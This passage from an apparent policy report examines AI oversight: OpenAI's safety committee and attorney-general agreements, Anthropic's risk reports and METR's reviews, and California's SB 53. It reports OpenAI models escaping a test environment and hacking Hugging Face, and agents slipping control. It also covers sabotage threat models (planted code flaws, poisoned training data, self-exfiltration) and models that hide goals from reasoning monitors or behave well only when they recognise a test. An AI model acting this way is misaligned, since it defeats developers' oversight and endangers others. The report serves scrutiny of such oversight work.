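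OpenAI's committee comes fairly close to the independence from managers that Braithwaite wanted, since Altman is the only executive on either board and is not on the committee. It is less independent of the company's financial success. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth some $130 billion, and will get more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worried that this could bias the committee towards speed. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported that Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, also thought the committee needed more independence.

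For the attorneys general, much depends on what OpenAI has to tell them. California's agreement provides the following.

| Event | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit is about to consent to a change in the company's control or mission, a cut in its own rights over the company, or a move of either headquarters out of the state | At least 21 days' written notice with all material facts, and experts at the nonprofit's expense |
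| A material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| The contract that gives the committee its approval right | A copy, and copies of any material amendments |
| Ordinary business | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with nonprofit directors twice a year, with "timely information" about operations |
| The release of a new model | No specific notice |
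| Leadership rejects the advisory group's advice, or the committee halts a release | No specific notice |

Jennings's office also planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter, alongside California's, according to Delaware Public Media (2025). An attorney general could use the quarterly meetings to ask about a particular model or a disagreement over its release, but only if someone knows enough to put the question on the agenda.

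By September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the September 2024 board resolution that gives the committee its powers nor the contract. The public therefore can't tell exactly which decisions count as "safety and security", or which of them the company must bring to the committee. After the Indian tests, those are the terms most worth reading.

### What a court could enforce

If the committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and the company released it anyway, the attorney general would have a strong case. Under the agreement, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A judge there would need little more than the committee's order and the release date, and would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous.

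Suppose the advisory group asks for a delay, leadership refuses, and the committee sides with leadership. The agreement does not require anyone to tell the attorney general. Even if an employee did, the state would have to show that the directors had neglected their duties or had weighed profits when they should have considered only the mission. The directors would presumably reply that they had read the test results and found the safeguards good enough. To answer that, the state would need people who could read the same results and perhaps repeat the tests.

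The agreement, which contains no right to test a model, gives it little help with this. The experts the nonprofit must pay for are there to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. Delaware's review of the restructuring relied on outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, who were well suited to judging whether the nonprofit was getting a fair share of the company. Judging whether a model's cyber safeguards can withstand an attack requires different expertise. California also stated in the agreement that it was relying solely on information and assurances from OpenAI, a position similar to the FAA's with Boeing.

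Leaving enforcement to lawyers is defensible, because attorneys general bring cases about medicines and car emissions without being chemists or engineers, and they hire experts when they need them. Not For Private Gain also argues that the states can intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, fails to stop a dangerous release. That seems legally right, but in practice the states would probably learn of such a failure only after something had gone wrong. A pre-release veto is supposed to prevent the harm.

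The agreements thus do more to preserve the committee's veto than to ensure that the committee uses it well. OpenAI cannot quietly abolish the committee or move it into the company. But when the committee approves a release, the two states treat its judgement as a substitute for an outside check.

### Use of the powers up to December 2026

In May 2026, Kolter testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said the committee had formally requested delays to model releases twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays many other times. He also said it had met no pushback. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's procedure constrains releases, because a company that wanted only the appearance of a check would have little reason to accept delays.

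Kolter's testimony is not evidence that the agreements led to the delays. The published extracts do not identify the models or give dates, so the delays may have come before the agreements of October 2025, and Kolter had said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. It is also not public how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI fixed in the meantime. The delays became public because Kolter had to answer questions under oath, six months after he had declined to answer a similar question from a reporter.

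The committee may also lack the resources to examine the company closely. Its four members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners have an interest in finding fault, and OpenAI may give the committee help it has not announced. But without staff of their own, the directors would depend heavily on what the company chose to show them.

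In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The safety committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it includes the company's testing practices. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation, but has not said whether the committee knew about earlier failures to contain models.

Both attorneys general responded. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. His office then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a broader inquiry described in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware had served its own subpoena by early November. On 16 November, California sued both the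 nonprofit and the company.

The state's allegations, which no court has yet tested, suggest that it may have learned little from the regular meetings. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says its subpoenas produced mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every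 major AI lab has found.

California brought the case under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which it could also use against a developer that had never signed an agreement with it. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits it made from them. By early December 2026, neither state had publicly accused OpenAI of breaching the 2025 agreements or gone to court to enforce the committee's veto. The attorneys general's questions at their quarterly meetings, and OpenAI's answers, remained private.

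## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes long reports on the dangers of its models and lets outside reviewers it chooses read fuller versions. The main reviewer has been METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks. METR has found weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments but has mostly agreed with the conclusions.

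### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic published the first of these reports in October 2025, five months after releasing Claude Opus 4, the model the report mainly discusses. Anthropic wrote it as practice for a document that its policy would require once a model passed a capability threshold that none had yet reached. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help bring about a later catastrophe. For example, a model working inside Anthropic might plant a hidden flaw in the company's code or tamper with the training data for its successor. The report's main claim was that this risk was very low but not negligible.

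Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that Anthropic had reached a risk level set in advance, when they were only describing the level they believed existed.

The report examines nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, including a model copying itself out of the company or distorting decisions inside a government. Three general claims about Opus 4 support the report's conclusion on each one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed all three claims.

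| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | METR's verdict | One of METR's objections |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. | Agreed | Very expensive supporting software might make it reliable at hour-long programming tasks, though METR thought this would still fall far short of what sabotage requires. |
| On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. | Mostly agreed | Hiding a bad goal may be a simple task, because the model could just learn not to mention the goal. |
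| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next. | Mostly agreed | It might recognise a test without writing anything that shows it has, and behave well for that reason. |

Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, a search for unwanted goals, the behaviour of models already in use, and a description of its safeguards. Anthropic also cited trials in which researchers planted a hidden flaw in a model and auditors tried to find it. METR was unimpressed by these trials because the planted flaws were broad and easy to trigger, while the worry is about subtle ones.

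### What METR could check

METR's review began on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave it the full report, a draft review by an internal team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm.

Monitors read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR ran no test of its own, but its precise question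 about something the report's argument depended on led Anthropic to correct an overconfident answer.

Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had done only one interview by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

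METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its final review listed three significant objections and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Two of the significant objections were that Opus 4 could keep bad goals out of its reasoning and that it could recognise tests. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. Without precautions, even a fairly weak model might succeed.

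METR found these objections tolerable largely because Opus 4 was not very capable. This was reasonable in 2025, but limited capability provides less reassurance with each new model.

The public version left out relatively little, mostly technical details of training, and METR thought the redactions were fair. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication and changed nothing. Bowman and colleagues said the exercise had supported changes to Anthropic's training that were intended to make its models' reasoning easier to monitor.

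### The current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, plus any internal model that Anthropic believes poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose notable cases in which its practice departed from what the last report described.

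Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. This lets the directors see objections that management rejected. The two executives need approval from the board and the Trust only when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

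Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted so heavily that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

Anthropic picks the reviewer, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer's revenue, reputation and success also should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

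Anthropic may redact the public report for reasons such as legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but it has to disclose each redaction. The outside reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer also comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

Nothing in the policy lets an adverse review stop a release. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The executives may have signed off before the comments arrive. Risk reports are also scheduled separately from model releases, so customers may have been using a model for months by the time it is reviewed. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require outside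 review of that analysis. After a bad review, the executives could still change their minds, or the board could press them to. Once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

### Commitments that Anthropic weakened or dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now promises less, and the current policy's list of past revisions records this change and several smaller ones.

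| Date | Earlier commitment | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Carry out a full assessment after three months of improvements to a model | Six months, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | A general promise to reconsider the thresholds after each upgrade in safeguards |
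| May 2025 | Protect model weights against all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a state | An exemption for all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state |
| February 2026 | Hold back any dangerous model until its safeguards are adequate, whatever competitors do | Company plans, recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to delay that depend on competitors |
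| July 2026 | Share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance | Share them with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with the rest |

Anthropic made the February change because of competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

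Two promises to delay remain in Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the case Anthropic was worried about, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one of them is careless. For situations outside the two promises, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

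Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

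Critics were not satisfied with this. One of them, replying under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but said it had broken promises that people had relied on and had made future agreements between companies and governments harder. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

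Karnofsky is right that the old wording left Anthropic free to change it, but that freedom is also the problem for an outsider. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the Trust, so the old promise could constrain a release only as long as the company's leaders wanted it to.

### The reports and reviews of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report in early March, and METR published reviews of both versions.

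The company's first full risk report, also from February, argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged that this section did not adequately support its conclusion, but did not find the conclusion itself wrong. Anthropic supplied more evidence and planned changes to the text, and METR published an updated review next to the original. METR's review went further than any other in rejecting Anthropic's reasoning. By May, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months, and the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict it.

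Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and examined Mythos 5, one of the two models that a US order had taken off the market in June, and an unreleased system called Model 2. The eight main claims in its argument about sabotage do not include the pilot report's first defence, that models are unreliable at long tasks. The argument now depends more on Anthropic's ability to find dangerous goals in its models and to contain the damage if it misses them. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, an objection METR had raised about Opus 4 ten months earlier.

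The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The episode supports the rule that a report must disclose departures from described practice, because a company polishing its image would have preferred to leave this out. It also means the February report had given readers too favourable a picture. METR's May review dealt only with automated research and was not designed to catch this.

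The most important disagreement was about the speed of AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The policy gives an example of doubling in which the baseline is a year when computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, making the effective scale of training nine times larger. At double speed, the company would make two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold increase.

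On 8 July, Anthropic revised this threshold so that it would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The August report described Anthropic's position on 15 July, one week later. Anthropic disclosed and explained the revision, and there is no sign that the revision decided the August result, but it shows how much control the company has over when outside review becomes compulsory.

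In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

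METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) noted that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that METR, in a separate assessment, estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's review showed readers how close the call was, which they could not have learned from "less than two" alone.

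For the separate assessment, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but it will apply to more of the evidence as AI takes over more of the research, so the public may see the least evidence when the risk is highest.

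On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models. METR's review may have had some influence, but Anthropic had already warned investors in a filing that it might meet the threshold very soon. Zinner points out that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the announcement, said that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the system card was about one model and the announcement was about the pace of research. It remains unclear whether the rule on compulsory review, which refers to a "highly capable" model, now applies. The policy lists outside review, stronger security and closer monitoring of Anthropic's AI development among the steps the company plans to take at the threshold, but it does not list a pause.

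At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company first wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The delay shows that safety concerns can change Anthropic's schedule, but it is not evidence that an outside reviewer can.

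### Safety cases and their critics

The risk reports bear on a wider debate about whether AI companies should write safety cases. Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety cases could help with both self-regulation and government regulation. Developers know their models best, so it makes sense for them to show that the models are safe. They can also adapt an argument when tests go out of date, which they can't do with a fixed checklist. AISI has since helped to draft a template for one common type, the inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model isn't capable of the harm in question. The pilot's claim about complex tasks was an argument of this kind.

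Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that future models would need, but the company found such lists too rigid. The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and says the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

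Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who approach safety cases from safety engineering, argued in March 2026 that AI researchers had borrowed the idea from older industries without enough of the established practice. They reworked existing sketches of AI safety cases, on deceptive models and on chemical and biological weapons, to show how the older methods could help.

The complaint that AI safety cases focus too narrowly on deployment applies only partly to Anthropic's reports, which appear several times a year, cover some models that the company uses only internally, and record changes in its practice. But the pilot covered a model already on the market, too late to influence its design, and the current policy does not require a finished risk report before a model's training starts.

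Anthropic's reports also lack an agreed standard of acceptable risk like the one British offshore operators share with their regulator. Anthropic judges for itself whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A reviewer can find the reasoning poor, as METR did in May, but cannot say the model fails a standard, because neither the policy nor the law sets one.

Anthropic's risk reports do better on readership than the Nimrod safety case did. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. METR also read and questioned the evidence, which the Nimrod's independent adviser did not do.

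### METR's access and independence

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies have given it free access to models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This makes it more independent than a paid consultant. But it needs the companies' cooperation to do its work, which gives it some reason to avoid antagonizing them. The May review suggests that METR will publish unwelcome findings anyway.

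In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This could fix the main weakness of the pilot review, in which METR could compare the company's answers with only one employee's account. METR has also begun to write its own risk assessments instead of only checking the developer's, so it can examine dangers that a company left out. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating outside their developers' control.

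METR's main power is that it can publish its findings. Under the terms of its November reviews, Anthropic could remove confidential material, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether they affected its findings. This gives Anthropic a reason to fix weak arguments before publication, and it did fix several. Because material can be removed, outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the evidence. A favourable verdict is valuable to a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was that month, and officials without their own testers may be tempted to treat it as a substitute for a government check.

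The Trust could make these reviews more regular by requesting one for every report. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report when it appeared, and thought it should at least do so next time. METR's later review went ahead because Anthropic agreed to it. METR had no legal right to see the private version, so if Anthropic had refused, the public would have known only that the speed-up was less than two.

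## California's law making published frameworks binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before then, a developer that ignored its own framework had usually only broken a promise. The largest developers can now face a penalty for doing so. The state does not approve the frameworks or the release of models.

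SB 53 is a compromise. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, earlier wrote SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of developers' safety practices and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, and SB 53 contains neither requirement, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local recounts. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch".

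### Duties under the act

The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The act, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, gives large frontier developers different duties from other frontier developers.

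| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report with each new or substantially modified model | Give the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
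| False or misleading statements | Make none about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Make none about whether the company follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition excludes harms that affect people one at a time, even if they eventually affect many people.

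The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and how it reviews the evidence when deciding on a release. The company can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Until it does, outsiders may be reading a version the company no longer follows.

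A developer can include its report on a new model in the system card and must publish it no later than the model's release. The invented developer in the first section could publish its report at the same moment it released Heron, before anyone in the state government had a chance to read it.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't give any official a specific right to read that text, so the attorney general would have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

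Evidence of a breach may have to come from inside the company, as it did with the GPT-4 tests in India. The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act's list of protected recipients does not include the press or watchdog groups.

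The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are liable. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a company that ran a model for 90 days without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation or 90. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

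### How much of the standard the company writes

The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company. Suppose Heron's developer promises that two outside teams will attack the model's safeguards before every release, while a competitor writes that it may consult outside experts where appropriate. Both have described their approach to outside assessment, as the act requires. If each then releases a model that no outsider has tested, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public is no safer with the second company's model.

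California's law requires each company to explain how it defines its thresholds but does not say where they should be. A company that sets its biology threshold low will often have to add safeguards, and it breaks the law if it skips them, while a company that sets the threshold very high may never reach it.

Like Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, SB 53 penalises companies that break their own rules, but it does not require an agency to approve those rules first. California also cannot reject a weak framework the way Britain's offshore regulator could reject a safety case.

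This omission is more serious because existing frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or stated the capability at which it would pause development.

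These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly. But SB 53 holds companies to what they wrote. The companies with the lowest and highest scores could both comply, and the one with the more detailed framework would have more commitments it could violate. A duty to follow a framework cannot stop a launch that the framework doesn't forbid, and some of the frameworks METR compared set no conditions for holding back a launch.

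There is still a reasonable case for California's approach. A state that approved frameworks would need people able to judge them, and a company could cite that approval to defend itself against later complaints. SB 53 offers no such defence. It also stops a company from quietly dropping a rule that gets in the way of a launch. The legislature recognised that publication would not be enough, writing in findings reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

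### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under the act began within six weeks, over which safeguards OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the release as the first the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under the framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but it chose to treat the model as High and said this activated "the associated safeguards".

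OpenAI did apply some safeguards. According to *Cyber Safety*, its page for software developers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Automated monitors also sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These measures address misuse by customers. The framework has separate safeguards against misalignment, which are supposed to prevent the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

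The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that a High rating in cybersecurity required the misalignment safeguards too, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It added that its tests had not shown such autonomy in the model and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

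OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense, because a model that loses track of long tasks has less opportunity to carry out a plan of its own. But OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks of how long models can work alone.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, also supports the group's reading of the text. Published long before the dispute, it described cybersecurity as the only category in which a High rating triggered misalignment safeguards, and it did not mention autonomy as a further condition. It also criticized the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague.

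OpenAI's timing is harder to defend than its interpretation of the framework. If it had noticed the ambiguity before the release, it could have followed the act's procedure by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. Instead, it explained the rule in a document released with the model the rule was supposed to govern. If the law allows this, a company can resolve any ambiguity in its own favour when it releases a model.

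The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, and OpenAI could try to use it in court. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so OpenAI would need to persuade the judge that its reading was correct, or that the act did not bind it to this part of the *Preparedness Framework* at all. The act has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework isn't a contract, and nobody yet knows whether they would read it the same way.

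The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had not announced any finding. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the apparent breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies. They can choose their own plan and change it when they need to, as long as they follow it and are honest about it.

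The act allowed a small group with no inside access to compare two public documents and file a complaint alleging a breach of the law within days of a release. But settling the allegation requires the autonomy test results and the advisory group's reasoning, which outsiders don't have. OpenAI defended itself by citing its internal group's judgement, which is a mild form of shielding.

### OpenAI's second framework

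On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it said meets its duty under SB 53. The document is also a public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

The two documents overlap a good deal. For example, Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons in the new framework uses the same test as the "High" threshold in the old one, which is whether a model gives novices meaningful help. The documents differ most in what happens when a model reaches a tier.

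| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No release of a "High" model until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Development | A "Critical" model needs safeguards while it is still in development | No express duty to add safeguards or stop during development |
| High cyber capability | Calls for misalignment safeguards, on conditions that OpenAI and the Midas Project dispute | Tier 2 describes a similar capability but names no particular safeguards |
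| Manipulation of people | Not a tracked category | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

The legal framework contains few statements that OpenAI could clearly violate. OpenAI writes that it "may" obtain input from outside experts, implements "appropriate" safety mitigations, and decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Its assessment process applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The Midas Project would struggle to find a clause to cite if it repeated its February complaint against this document, because the tiers don't come with fixed safeguards.

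Some commitments are firmer. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It says it treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It will publish material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, as the act requires, after presenting them to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

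Adding manipulation also widened OpenAI's written commitments. In 2025 the company had dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework*, arguing that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing and noted that the earlier version had a "Critical" threshold for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. SB 53 does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so Europe probably influenced the addition more than California did.

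The difference over development soon mattered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It also gave the Hugging Face breach as a reason for slowing down, so the threshold was not the only factor. Only the *Preparedness Framework*, which California may be unable to enforce, requires safeguards during development at that level.

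California may still be able to enforce the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says the two frameworks together set out its practices, and the legal one refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that this makes at least those details binding. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything OpenAI says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. But a company can claim that it made a statement in good faith, so proving that the statement was misleading is harder than proving that the company skipped a required step.

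### Whether binding a text weakens it

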